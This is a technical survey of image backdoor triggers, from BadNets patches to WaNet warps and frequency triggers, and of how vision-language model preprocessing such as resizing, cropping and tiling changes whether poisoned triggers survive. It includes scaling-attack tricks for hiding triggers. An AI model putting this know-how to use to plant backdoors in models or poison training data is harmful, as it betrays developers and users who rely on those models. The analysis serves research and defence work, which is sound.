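# Image Triggers from Classifier Backdoor Research in Vision-Language Models

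## Trigger designs from image classifiers and how a vision-language model reads an image

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. Research on image backdoors started in 2017 with classifiers, networks that give each picture one label from a fixed list. Within about four years, researchers had developed triggers that used stickers, faint overlays, slight distortions, changes to a picture's frequency content, and ordinary objects such as sunglasses. Vision-language models (VLMs) take an image together with text and answer in text. They process the image in more stages than a classifier does, and whether an old trigger still works depends on how it changes the pixels and how much of that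 change remains after those stages.

Suppose a company trains a road-sign classifier on 1,000 photographs, 100 of which an attacker has altered. Each altered photograph shows a stop sign with a small yellow square on it, the trigger, and is labeled "speed limit". The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's chosen output, is 10%. The company's test photographs contain no yellow squares, and the classifier does well on them. The attacker then photographs 200 other stop signs with the square attached, and the classifier labels 180 of them as speed limits. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output, is 90%. An ASR means little without the accuracy on clean images, because a classifier that labeled every image "speed limit" would have an ASR of 100%.

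### The trigger families

The patch trigger is the plainest design: a small visible pattern pasted over part of the image. Write $x$ for the clean image, $t$ for the pattern, and $m$ for a mask that equals 1 where the pattern sits and 0 everywhere else. The triggered image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, tried this first on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a trigger as small as one bright pixel in the bottom right corner. The poisoned network gave the attacker's digit on at least 99.9% of the marked test images. They then moved to photographs of American road signs and used a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The poisoned networks classified 90% to 94% of marked stop signs as speed limits, and their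 average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three points of the honest network's 90%. Gu and his co-authors also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office. The network labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence.

A blended trigger mixes a second image faintly into the whole picture:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\, t,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. (A patch is the same mixture with $\alpha=1$ inside the mask and 0 outside it.) Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a sheet of random noise as $t$, against a face recogniser with 1,283 people to tell apart. They kept $\alpha$ low in the poisoned training photographs, where a human might look, and raised it at test time. The test ratio turns out to matter enormously. One network, which they trained with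 115 noise-blended photographs at $\alpha=0.2$, gave the attacker's label for 97.4% of test faces at $\alpha=0.5$ and for 1.8% at $\alpha=0.1$. An ASR for a blended trigger is close to uninterpretable unless the ratio comes with it.

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added stripes instead. Their trigger, which later papers call SIG, is a sine wave that runs across the picture:

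$$x'(i,j) = x(i,j) + \Delta \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right).$$

Here $i$ is the row, $j$ the column and $m$ the number of columns. $\Delta$ sets how strongly the stripes show, and $f$ is the number of full waves across the image; the road-sign experiments used $\Delta=20$ in training and $f=6$. Unusually, the SIG attacker adds stripes only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone, so a person who checks the training set finds no mislabelled pictures. However, the network is less likely to learn to rely on the stripes, because it could recognise those images without them. Barni and his co-authors had to corrupt a fifth of the target class and often had to strengthen the stripes at test time. For handwritten digits they used a plain brightness ramp, so the MNIST figures in their paper are not results for the sinusoid.

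A warping trigger adds nothing to the picture and moves its pixels slightly. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, build one fixed field of small shifts, $M$, and apply it to every poisoned image:

$$x' = \mathcal{W}(x, M), \qquad M = \phi\big(\uparrow(\psi(\mathrm{rand}_{[-1,1]}(k,k,2))\times s)\big).$$

The second formula, read from the inside outwards, starts with a random two-dimensional shift for each point of a $k\times k$ grid laid over the image. The function $\psi$ divides all the shifts by their mean absolute value, so that $s$ alone sets their average size. The arrow interpolates smoothly from the grid to every pixel, and $\phi$ clips the result so that no pixel takes its colour from outside the frame. The warp $\mathcal{W}$ then gives each pixel the colour at its shifted position, interpolating between neighbours when that position falls between pixels. With $k=4$ and $s=0.5$, the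 settings in the experiments, the warped set fooled people 28% of the time in an inspection test, against at most 7.7% for the four older triggers compared with it.

Nguyen and Tran found that networks trained in the ordinary way learned the backdoor from pixel-level artefacts rather than from the warp. To make the networks learn the warp, they added training images with a randomly disturbed warp and the correct label. Anyone who reuses the warp without this "noise mode" may therefore be testing a trigger made of interpolation residue, which image resizing would affect differently from the warp.

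All the triggers so far apply one fixed change to every image. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced ISSBA, which changes each image differently. A neural network $G$ takes an image and a short string and returns $x' = G(x)$, the image with the string hidden in it as faint noise. Training a second network to recover the string keeps it readable, and further loss terms keep the change small. To test how much the image-specific noise matters, Li and colleagues computed the noise for one image and added it to another. On ImageNet photographs the ASR fell from 99.5% to 23.3%, so the backdoor there depends on the match between noise and image. On faces the ASR stayed at 98.1%, which they tentatively attribute to faces resembling one another.

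Frequency-domain triggers start from another description of the image. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) sets out the usual tool, the discrete cosine transform, which writes a picture as a sum of cosine waves. For an $N\times N$ image the weight of the wave with vertical frequency $u$ and horizontal frequency $v$ is

$$X(u,v)=c_u c_v\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}x(i,j)\cos\frac{\pi(2i+1)u}{2N}\cos\frac{\pi(2j+1)v}{2N},$$

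with $c_u$ and $c_v$ as scaling constants. Low frequencies carry broad shading and high ones carry fine detail. Natural images hold most of their energy in the low ones. The attack in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021), known as FTrojan, adds a fixed amount to a few chosen weights,

$$X'(u,v) = X(u,v)+\delta \quad\text{for the chosen } (u,v),$$

and transforms back, which leaves a faint ripple. By default it changes one middle frequency, (15, 15), and one high frequency, (31, 31), in the two colour channels of the image and leaves the brightness channel alone. The paper reports a high ASR at poisoning rates of roughly 0.1% to 1%, provided that $\delta$ exceeds a threshold; the same change in the red, green and blue channels works less well. SIG's stripes are a frequency trigger in all but name, since they too put energy at one chosen frequency.

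*FIBA* (2021), a design for medical images, goes to the other end of the spectrum. It uses the Fourier transform, which gives each wave an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). With $A$ for amplitude and $P$ for phase, the triggered image is

$$x' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big((1-\alpha)A_x+\alpha A_t,\; P_x\big).$$

The attack blends the trigger image's amplitudes into the photograph's and keeps the photograph's phase. Phase holds most of what makes a scene recognisable, so the layout stays intact while the picture takes on some of the low-frequency character of $t$. The triggers of FTrojan and FIBA occupy different parts of the spectrum, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other, even though the two attacks are often grouped together.

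A semantic trigger is an ordinary object or concept in the scene, such as a pair of glasses the attacker wears, and needs no pixel formula. Chen and his co-authors first pasted glasses onto faces digitally, and about 57 poisoned photographs gave an ASR of around 90%. They then photographed five friends in real sunglasses and reading glasses, from five angles each. To make the real objects work, they had to mix real photographs with the edited ones in the poisoned data. In each test, the network had never seen the test person wearing the glasses. With sunglasses, two of the five people triggered the backdoor in every photograph after 40 poisoned examples, but the other three did not, even after 200. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested seven physical objects as triggers for face recognition, using 3,205 photographs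 of ten volunteers. They conclude that physical triggers can be highly successful if the attacker configures them carefully around the constraints of real objects.

| Trigger | Classifier task and input size in pixels | Poisoned share of training data | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 20 × 20 square (Li and colleagues) | objects, 224 × 224 | 10% | 99.7% |
| Same square at 10% opacity (Li and colleagues) | objects, 224 × 224 | 10% | 95.8% |
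| Hidden code (Li and colleagues) | objects, 224 × 224 | 10% | 99.5% |
| Noise blended over the whole image (Chen and colleagues) | faces, 47 × 55 | about 0.02% | 97.4% at test ratio 0.5 |
| Sinusoid (Barni and colleagues) | road signs, 32 × 32 | 20% of one class, about 1.25% of all | 26% to 93%, by target sign and test strength |
| Warp (Nguyen and Tran) | digits, objects, road signs, faces, 28 × 28 to 64 × 64 | 10% | 98.8% to 99.9% |

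Only the three results from Li and colleagues share a dataset, a network and a poisoning rate, so only they can be compared. Their "Blended" trigger is a faint square in one corner, whereas Chen's covers the entire picture, and later papers use the same name for both. Barni's figures make the attack look more effective than it was overall, because they average over the seven classes where it worked best. Several of these triggers became known through tests on images smaller than a desktop icon, where the network received exactly the pixels that the attacker had prepared.

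### One image's path through a VLM

LLaVA is an openly available family of VLMs, and much of the backdoor research on VLMs uses LLaVA-1.5. An example input is the photograph of the stop sign with the yellow square, paired with the question "What does this sign mean?"

First, preprocessing code resizes the photograph to the input size, crops or pads it if it is not square, and normalises its colour values. In LLaVA-1.5 the result measures 336 by 336 pixels, as *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes. This step has no learned parameters, and it affects the yellow square, a faint overlay and a half-pixel warp quite differently.

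The vision encoder turns these pixels into features. LLaVA uses a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. This version cuts a 336-by-336-pixel image into 24 rows of 24 squares, each 14 by 14 pixels. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the output as a table of 576 rows and 1,024 columns, with one feature vector for each square. A 20-pixel patch in the bottom right corner of the image would touch four squares, while a blended image or a sinusoid touches all 576. The encoder's layers pass information between squares, so the patch's influence can spread well beyond those four.

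Next, the projector maps each feature vector into the space in which the language model represents words. In the original LLaVA this was a single matrix. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) writes it as

$$H_v = W\cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v),$$

where $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the encoder and $H_v$ the resulting sequence of visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network, as *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) explains. Each visual token has the same width as a word's vector, 5,120 numbers in the larger version of the model.

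The visual tokens stand in front of the tokens of the question, and the language model, Vicuna in LLaVA's case, processes the whole sequence and writes its answer one token at a time. With $E$ for the encoder, $P$ for the projector, $I$ for the preprocessed image and $q$ for the question, the probability of an answer $y$ is

$$p(y\mid q, I)=\prod_{n} p\big(y_n \mid y_{<n},\, q,\, P(E(I))\big).$$

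Other VLMs connect vision and language differently. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on these models, mentions Flamingo, which feeds visual features into the language model through extra attention layers, and InstructBLIP, which compresses the visual tokens before passing them to the language model.

### Which parts instruction tuning trains

*Large Multimodal Models* (2023) describes LLaVA's two training stages. The alignment stage updates only the projector, using captioned images. The instruction-tuning stage updates the projector and the language model together, using examples that each contain an image, an instruction and a desired answer. The encoder stays frozen in both stages. For LLaVA-1.5, instruction tuning makes one pass over 665,000 examples, at one-fiftieth of the learning rate used in the alignment stage.

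This recipe is common but not universal. The model in *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) also keeps the language model's weights fixed and trains the projector plus LoRA adapters, which are small added matrices that adjust a large network with less computation. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that in practice only a subset of the language model's parameters may change. The LLaVA-1.5 experiments in *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* tune the entire model. Published attacks mostly follow the recipe. Of the ten that *BackdoorVLM* tabulates, five train only the connector between the two networks, three train the projector and the language model, one trains everything, and one, BadVision, trains the vision encoder itself.

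### Two differences from a classifier

A trigger for a model with a frozen encoder has to work through features the encoder has already learned. Gu and his co-authors trained every layer of their digit classifier on poisoned data, and they later found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger. Their road-sign network had groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. Training created these detectors, and a frozen encoder cannot learn new ones. In the formula above, the image enters only through $E(I)$, so if a trigger leaves the encoder's output unchanged, the model gives the same answers with and without it, however the projector and language model are tuned. If the trigger changes the features slightly, the projector and language model have to amplify the difference, and only experiments can show whether they do.

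In one classifier experiment, clean pretrained features did not block backdoors, but they changed how many poisoned photographs each trigger needed. Chen et al. repeated their attacks on VGG-Face, a 38-layer face network, keeping 37 layers pretrained on clean data and training only the last layer on the poisoned set. The Hello Kitty blend needed 1,154 poisoned photographs to reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.7%, whereas a network trained from scratch had reached 95.7% with 230. Digitally pasted sunglasses needed 230 photographs instead of 57 for an ASR slightly above 90%. The random-noise blend became easier to learn, reaching an ASR of 99.9% with far fewer poisoned photographs than the Hello Kitty blend required. It is unclear how far these results carry over to VLMs, because CLIP learned from captions rather than faces, and a projector plus a language model can learn far more complicated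 mappings than one final layer.

VLMs also differ from classifiers in their output, which is free text rather than a label that either matches the attacker's target or doesn't. The *BackdoorVLM* benchmark sorts the outputs attackers want into five kinds: a fixed refusal, a normal answer with an attacker's sentence appended, compliance with harmful requests, a fluent description in which one concept replaces another, and a description of a different picture. Each needs its own rule for success. Matching the text is enough to check a fixed refusal, but deciding whether a model complied with a harmful request takes judgement. LLaVA-1.5 with no backdoor already meets the benchmark's criterion for harmful compliance on 35.6% of test requests, so the useful measure is the gap between the rates with and without the trigger. A classifier also does the same task every time, whereas a VLM's user may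 ask for a caption, a count or a translation, and a backdoor that works for captions may do nothing for other requests.

### Two meanings of "surviving instruction tuning"

Papers use this phrase for two separate events. The first is learning, in which the model picks up the link between trigger and answer from poisoned examples in the instruction-tuning data. Preprocessing, the frozen encoder and the poisoning rate all affect whether this happens. The second is persistence, in which a working backdoor remains after further fine-tuning on clean examples. A trigger could succeed at one and fail at the other, so a high ASR straight after poisoned tuning shows that the model learned the backdoor but not whether it will persist.

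Gu and his co-authors ran the classic test of whether a backdoor survives retraining. They kept the convolutional layers of the backdoored American road-sign network and retrained its three final layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A counterpart trained without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the sticker alone explains little of the drop. When they multiplied the input weights of the trigger-sensitive neurons by 20 before the retraining, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, and accuracy on clean signs fell by several points. The attacker could still make wrong answers more likely but could no longer choose which wrong answer the network gave. These figures measure lost accuracy, not ASR.

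The Swedish result does not apply directly to a typical VLM. The road-sign backdoor persisted in layers that the new owner did not retrain. When an attacker poisons a VLM's instruction tuning, the backdoor is in the projector, the language model or both, which a later owner's clean fine-tuning usually updates. Attacks that alter the encoder, such as BadVision, are closer to the Swedish case, because fine-tuning with a frozen encoder does not change the poisoned weights.

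## What resizing and cropping do to each trigger, by calculation

Preprocessing follows fixed rules, so its effect on a trigger can be calculated. The sizes, strengths and frequencies below are calculations from published preprocessing rules and trigger settings, not measurements of a model.

The example photograph is 640 pixels wide and 480 high, a common size in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs that many VLM backdoor studies use. Its trigger is a white 20 by 20 pixel square in the bottom right corner, which *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) gives as a typical BadNets trigger.

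### Four preprocessors

OpenAI's published CLIP code resizes a picture so that its shorter side matches the encoder's input size, then keeps only the central square. For an encoder that takes 224 pixels, the scale factor is $r = 224/480 = 0.467$. The photograph becomes about 299 by 224 pixels, and the crop removes about 37 columns from each side (80 in the original), a quarter of the photograph in total. The white square was in the last 20 columns, so the crop removes it, and the encoder receives the same image whether or not the trigger was added.

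LLaVA-1.5's original code pads the photograph instead of cropping it. It adds plain bars above and below to make the picture 640 pixels square, then shrinks it to 336, so $r = 336/640 = 0.525$. The white square survives at 10.5 pixels a side, smaller than one of the encoder's 14-pixel squares. The version in Hugging Face's library, which many researchers use to run the model, follows CLIP's crop by default. This crop removes the corner square here too. According to the library's documentation, users need to turn on padding to match the original. If a paper reports only that the target was LLaVA-1.5, readers therefore can't tell whether a corner patch survived.

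Tiling preprocessors preserve more detail by cutting a picture into several pieces, each the size of the encoder's input. LLaVA-NeXT, the 2024 successor to LLaVA-1.5, selects a canvas size from a short list. For the example photograph, it selects 672 by 672 pixels, enlarges the photograph slightly to 672 by 504, pads it to fill the canvas, and cuts the result into four tiles. The encoder also receives an overview, the whole photograph squashed to 336 by 336. The white square therefore appears twice, measuring 21 by 21 pixels in one tile and 10.5 by 14 pixels in the overview. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision uses up to four tiles of 560 by 560 pixels. It keeps this photograph at its original size and splits it across two tiles, with the white square intact in the second.

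Alibaba's Qwen-VL models from Qwen2-VL onwards have no fixed input size. In Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, one visual token covers a block of 28 by 28 pixels, and the preprocessor rounds each side of the picture to the nearest multiple of 28. The example becomes 644 by 476 pixels, or 23 × 17 = 391 tokens, and the white square hardly changes. The preprocessor shrinks a picture substantially only when its pixel count exceeds a limit, which users can lower to save memory. With a limit of one million pixels, a 12-megapixel phone photograph would shrink to 0.29 of its original width.

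| Preprocessor | Photograph at the encoder | Scale $r$ | White square, in pixels | Finest detail kept, in cycles per original pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP at 224 | 224 × 224, sides cut off | 0.467 | gone | 0.233 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with padding | 336 × 252, plus bars | 0.525 | 10.5 × 10.5 | 0.263 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, tiles | 672 × 504 over four tiles | 1.05 | 21 × 21 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, overview | 336 × 336, squashed | 0.525 across, 0.7 down | 10.5 × 14 | 0.263 across, 0.35 down |
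| Llama 3.2 Vision | 640 × 480 over two tiles | 1.0 | 20 × 20 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 644 × 476 | 1.006 across, 0.992 down | 20.1 × 19.8 | 0.5 across, 0.496 down |

BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, two older models that still appear in many backdoor studies, squash the picture to 224 by 224 pixels without cropping. The white square reaches their encoders as a rectangle of about 7 by 9 pixels.

### What remains of a patch

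In LLaVA-1.5, the shrunken white square falls entirely inside one of the encoder's 576 image patches and fills 56% of it, so only one feature vector carries the trigger at first. The trigger may still work, because later layers can spread that information to other vectors and a solid white area is easy to detect.

Shrinking an image reduces the contrast of a random-noise patch as well as its size. *BackdoorVLM* uses a 30-pixel patch of Gaussian noise, and *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, a study built mainly on the model OpenFlamingo, uses a 16-pixel one. The resizer averages neighbouring pixels, so their differences partly cancel. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, its standard deviation falls to roughly $r$ times its original value. The 30-pixel patch would reach LLaVA-1.5's encoder at 15.75 pixels a side with about half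 its contrast. A plain white or yellow square loses area but keeps its colour.

Both of these studies paste the patch at a random place in each image, which reduces the effect of a crop but does not eliminate it. If a 30-pixel patch is equally likely to land anywhere in the example photograph, CLIP's crop removes the whole patch in 16% of cases and part of it in another 10%. The crop affects training images in the same way. *BackdoorVLM* reaches a poisoning rate of about 1% with 200 poisoned examples. If a crop had removed the trigger from 16% of them, about 33 examples would pair a clean-looking picture with the attacker's answer. Those examples would weaken the backdoor by teaching the model that the answer does not depend on the trigger.

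The size of the original photograph matters as much as the size of the patch. A phone picture of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels is shrunk by a factor of 12 for LLaVA-1.5, which leaves a 20-pixel patch less than two pixels wide. Experiments on COCO don't cover this case because nearly all COCO photographs are close to the example's size. Describing a trigger as "a 20-pixel patch" is therefore incomplete without the size of the picture.

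### The finest detail that a smaller image can hold

A row of pixels can alternate between light and dark at most once every two pixels, which is 0.5 cycles per pixel. After scaling by $r$, each new pixel covers $1/r$ old ones. For $r$ below 1, the finest pattern the new image can hold is therefore

$$f_{\max} = 0.5\,r \quad\text{cycles per original pixel.}$$

Detail above this limit fades away if the resizer averages neighbouring pixels before it samples, while a resizer that only picks out pixels at intervals turns the detail into a false, coarser pattern, an effect called aliasing. The standard code for CLIP, LLaVA and the Qwen-VL models uses bicubic resizing, usually through the Pillow library, which widens its averaging window as the picture shrinks. Pillow's bicubic filter cuts detail off gradually, so a pattern exactly at the limit keeps about half its strength in each direction.

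For a blended trigger the calculation is short. Resizing replaces each pixel with a weighted average of old pixels, so apart from rounding it acts on the photograph and the trigger separately:

$$R\big((1-\alpha)x+\alpha t\big) = (1-\alpha)R(x)+\alpha R(t).$$

Resizing does not change the mixing ratio, so a Hello Kitty image blended at 0.2 becomes smaller but is still blended at 0.2. In a full-size overlay, the cartoon's head and bow are many pixels wide, far coarser than any limit in the table. CLIP's crop would trim an eighth of the cartoon from each side.

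Blended noise fares worse, for the same reason as a noise patch. Both LLaVA-1.5's resize and CLIP's preserve the blend ratio but cut the strength of the noise by about half. That could matter a good deal, because the success of Chen and colleagues' noise blend depended sharply on its strength at test time. The OpenFlamingo study also blends in noise, at a ratio of 0.2. *BackdoorVLM* uses the same ratio and the same name for its trigger but blends in Hello Kitty, which resizing weakens much less than noise.

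SIG's stripes are very coarse, with six waves across 640 pixels, or 0.0094 cycles per pixel. LLaVA-1.5's limit is 28 times higher, at 168 waves across the photograph. After the resize, each wave spans 56 pixels, or four encoder squares, and its strength is practically unchanged. CLIP's crop leaves four and a half of the six waves. *BackdoorVLM* also sets the frequency to 6, with an intensity of 40, twice the training strength that Barni and colleagues used on road signs. Resizing therefore would not explain a VLM's failure to learn this trigger.

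FTrojan is the attack with most to lose, and the result depends on a setting that is easy to overlook. In the cosine transform, moving one pixel along a row advances the wave with index $k$ by $k/2N$ of a cycle, where $N$ is the width of the block being transformed. FTrojan's released code works on blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. Its two default components, (15, 15) and (31, 31), then have frequencies of

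$$\frac{15}{64}=0.234 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{31}{64}=0.484$$

cycles per pixel in each direction. The higher one lies far above the limits for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, and Pillow's filter leaves practically nothing of it. The middle one falls almost exactly on the boundary. It is just above CLIP's limit of 0.233, where about a quarter of its strength would remain, and just below LLaVA-1.5's limit of 0.263, where about two-fifths would.

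Even Qwen2.5-VL's small resize disturbs the higher component. Stretching 640 columns to 644 shifts the new pixel grid gradually against the old one, by a total of four pixels across the image. The ripple survives where the grids line up but nearly vanishes where they are half a pixel apart, because each new pixel there averages a light column with a dark one. The encoder would therefore receive the ripple in some parts of the image and almost none of it in others. Llama 3.2 Vision doesn't resize the example, so it would preserve both components.

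These calculations assume 32-pixel blocks. If a researcher instead took one cosine transform of the whole photograph, index 31 would correspond to 31/1,280 = 0.024 cycles per pixel across the width, a broad ripple that every preprocessor in the table would preserve. Whether resizing erases a trigger therefore depends on the block size as well as the pair of indices.

Triggers that mix Fourier amplitudes survive resizing better when they change the low frequencies. *FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) extends this design to VLMs and finds that the low band activates the backdoor, while the middle and high bands hardly do. Its robustness tests cover JPEG compression and blur but not resizing.

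Calculation is less useful for the remaining designs. A neural network generates ISSBA's hidden code, so no formula gives its frequencies, and someone would have to measure the noise before and after a resize. Ordinary objects are large enough that the sampling limit matters little. Sunglasses 60 pixels wide still span more than two encoder squares in LLaVA-1.5. A crop can remove them only if they are near the edge of the image, where faces do not usually appear.

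### How far WaNet moves a pixel

Nguyen and Tran's formula, with the strength $s$ at 0.5, reads like an average shift of half a pixel. Their released code produces about half of that. It places the image on a coordinate scale that runs from −1 to 1, two units for the full height of $H$ pixels, and moves each sampling point by $s\,n/H$, where $n$ is the normalised random shift at that point. Converted to pixels, the movement along each axis is

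$$\frac{s\,n}{H}\cdot\frac{H-1}{2}\;\approx\;\frac{s\,n}{2}.$$

At the grid points, $n$ averages 1 in absolute value and reaches about 2, so with $s=0.5$ the typical shift is a quarter of a pixel and the largest is about half a pixel. These shifts are the same for any image size. A quarter of a pixel is 1/128 of the width of a 32-pixel image but only 1/2,560 of the width of the example photograph, so the warp is 20 times weaker in the photograph relative to its width.

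Resizing shrinks the shift further, to 0.13 pixels in LLaVA-1.5 and 0.12 in CLIP at 224. At a sharp vertical edge where the brightness jumps by 100 levels, a shift of a quarter of a pixel changes the pixels along the edge by 25 levels before LLaVA-1.5's resize and about 13 after it. On a soft gradient, such as a clear sky, the change in brightness is tiny and stays about the same after resizing.

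The warp also softens the image slightly, because it interpolates between pixels. At an offset of a quarter of a pixel, interpolation halves the strength of the finest detail a picture can hold, but it weakens the finest detail that survives LLaVA-1.5's resize by less than a quarter. Most of the softening is therefore in detail that the resize removes from clean and warped pictures alike. A network trained without the noise mode relies on this softening to detect the trigger, so the resize would remove much of its cue.

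Not all VLM studies use this warp. The OpenFlamingo study keeps the original $k=4$ and $s=0.5$, but *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets $k=224$ and $s=1$ and turns the noise mode off. With $k=4$, the random shifts are more than 200 pixels apart across the example photograph, and the picture bends gently between them. Setting $k=224$ puts them about three pixels apart, so neighbouring pixels move in unrelated directions, by half a pixel on average, producing a fine jitter closer to added texture than to a bend. Zhang and colleagues describe these settings as the standard configuration, but a success rate for their trigger is weak evidence about the warp that Nguyen and Tran designed.

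### Trigger first or preprocessing first

In what follows, $x$ is the clean photograph, $T$ adds the trigger, and $R$ preprocesses the image. When someone uploads a triggered photograph to a deployed VLM, the encoder receives $R(T(x))$. A researcher can instead add the trigger after preprocessing, which gives $T(R(x))$. The losses calculated above occur only in the first case. In the second, the trigger reaches the encoder at full size and strength, so the experiment does not test resizing.

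The order matters a lot for the corner patch. If the patch is pasted before the image is resized and padded, it reaches LLaVA-1.5 as about 110 white pixels inside one encoder square, next to whatever the photograph shows there. If it is pasted afterward, it covers 400 pixels, touches four encoder squares, and lands on the padding. The padding below the photograph fills the bottom 42 rows of the image, so the 20-pixel patch sits on a plain background that looks the same in every landscape picture, which makes it very easy to spot.

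Blended triggers survive resizing, but they too benefit from being added after preprocessing. For this photograph, 144 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 encoder squares contain only padding. A cartoon blended in before preprocessing doesn't appear in those squares, but one blended in afterwards covers them as well, with no photographic detail to obscure it.

If a researcher stores the photographs at 336 by 336 pixels, adds the triggers and then runs the official preprocessor, the preprocessor has nothing left to shrink or crop, so the encoder receives the trigger at full size. This setup is easy to mistake for the realistic one because the trigger is still added before preprocessing.

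The main VLM studies mostly don't state whether the trigger was added before or after resizing. *BackdoorVLM* comes closest. It describes adding its blended image and its sine wave to the "original image", which suggests that the trigger came first. If so, its 30-pixel patch shrank to under 16 pixels for LLaVA-1.5 but stayed at about 30 for Qwen2.5-VL, where it had 3.6 times the area. If shrinkage is what makes small patches fail, Qwen2.5-VL should learn this one much more readily than LLaVA-1.5 does.

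Zhang and colleagues paste a 30-pixel patch in the upper left corner and report near-total success on LLaVA-1.5. They therefore can't have pasted it on full-size photographs and then applied CLIP's crop, which would have deleted the patch from nearly every landscape picture. They probably add the trigger before colour values are normalised, because their blur and geometric defences operate on ordinary image objects and the trigger must be present before a defence can act on it. They may still resize the image before adding the trigger. *FreqDoor* also seems to add its trigger before normalisation, since its formula clips the triggered image to values between 0 and 1, the range pixels have before that step, but the paper gives no image size.

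The OpenFlamingo study, by contrast, seems to have added its triggers after preprocessing. Its supplement lists WaNet settings that match the options in Nguyen and Tran's code, including random rotations of up to 10 degrees and crops of up to 5 pixels. That code warps images that are already at the network's input size. The supplement also describes a "LowFrequency" trigger with a 32-by-32 window at position [31, 31]. If those numbers are cosine indices, as they are in FTrojan, the trigger is at the highest frequency available, despite its name. CLIP's resize to 224 pixels would have removed it, yet it succeeded more than 90% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned. Either the researchers added it after preprocessing, or the numbers mean something else. Neither clue is conclusive, so someone would need to check the experiment code before treating the results as evidence about resizing.

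The same uncertainty affects the study's simplest trigger, a 16-pixel patch, because a line in the supplement can be read two ways. The patch would reach the encoder at 7.5 pixels a side if it was added to a photograph of the example's size before CLIP's resize, and at 16 pixels a side, with 4.6 times the area, if it was added afterwards.

### A resize in training and a new one at test time

Halving a trigger's size does not necessarily make it less effective. If the same preprocessor handles the poisoned training images and the test images, the model is both trained and tested on the shrunken trigger. For the attack to work, $R(T(x))$ must differ from $R(x)$ by enough, and consistently enough, for the model to learn the difference. A 10.5-pixel white square may well meet that condition, but a patch that the crop removes or a ripple that the filter erases cannot.

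When a transform appears only at test time, the model has learned one version of the trigger but receives another. Suppose a defender shrinks the example photograph to 80% and pads it back to 640 by 480 before LLaVA-1.5's usual preprocessing. A 30-pixel patch in the upper left corner, which was 15.75 pixels wide at the encoder during training, is now 12.6 pixels wide. It has also moved 34 pixels to the right and 25 down, into different encoder squares. The patch is still clearly present, but whether the model responds to it as the same trigger is an open question. Zhang and colleagues use shrinking and padding, combined with mirroring and rotation, as a test-time defence.

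An attack might survive ordinary preprocessing and still fail against such a defence. If it resists the defence, it must have tolerated a change it was not trained on. Placing the trigger at random positions during training helps with shifts in position but does not prepare the model for a change of scale.

Ordinary use can produce the second situation by accident. Suppose an attacker trains with 20-pixel patches on COCO photographs and then pastes the same patch on a phone picture. The preprocessor has not changed, but it now shrinks the patch to 1.7 pixels instead of 10.5, so a change in photograph size affects this trigger as a new transform would.

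### When shrinking reveals a pattern

So far resizing has only weakened triggers or left them unchanged, but a crude resizer can also create one. If LLaVA-1.5's resize picked out pixels at intervals without averaging first, the ripple from FTrojan's higher-frequency component, at 0.484 cycles per pixel, would alias into a much coarser ripple instead of vanishing. The new ripple would have a period of about 13 pixels, close to the width of one encoder square.

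Image-scaling attacks exploit this weakness. A resizer that takes one pixel in every hundred discards the other 99, so an attacker who changes only the sampled pixels can alter the full-size picture faintly and still control the whole of the small one. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, combined this idea with data poisoning. The trigger is not obvious in their full-size training pictures, but it appears when the training code shrinks them. They report that the hidden backdoors worked as well as visible ones, and that the detection methods of the time were not enough to expose the manipulation. Their experiments were on image classifiers.

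*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) traced the weakness to resizers whose sampling window stays the same size however much the image shrinks. It recommends methods that average over the whole area each new pixel replaces. For systems that have to keep their old resizer, it proposes a filter that repairs suspicious pixels before scaling. Pillow's bicubic method widens its window in proportion to the shrinkage, so the standard preprocessors for CLIP and LLaVA already have most of this protection. A developer who switches to a faster resizer without the averaging step loses that protection.

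The attack is easier to hide when the picture shrinks more. When the example photograph is resized for LLaVA-1.5, even a resizer that copies single pixels would use 28% of the photograph's pixels, and changing that many would be hard to hide. The same resizer would use 0.7% of the pixels in the 12-megapixel phone picture.

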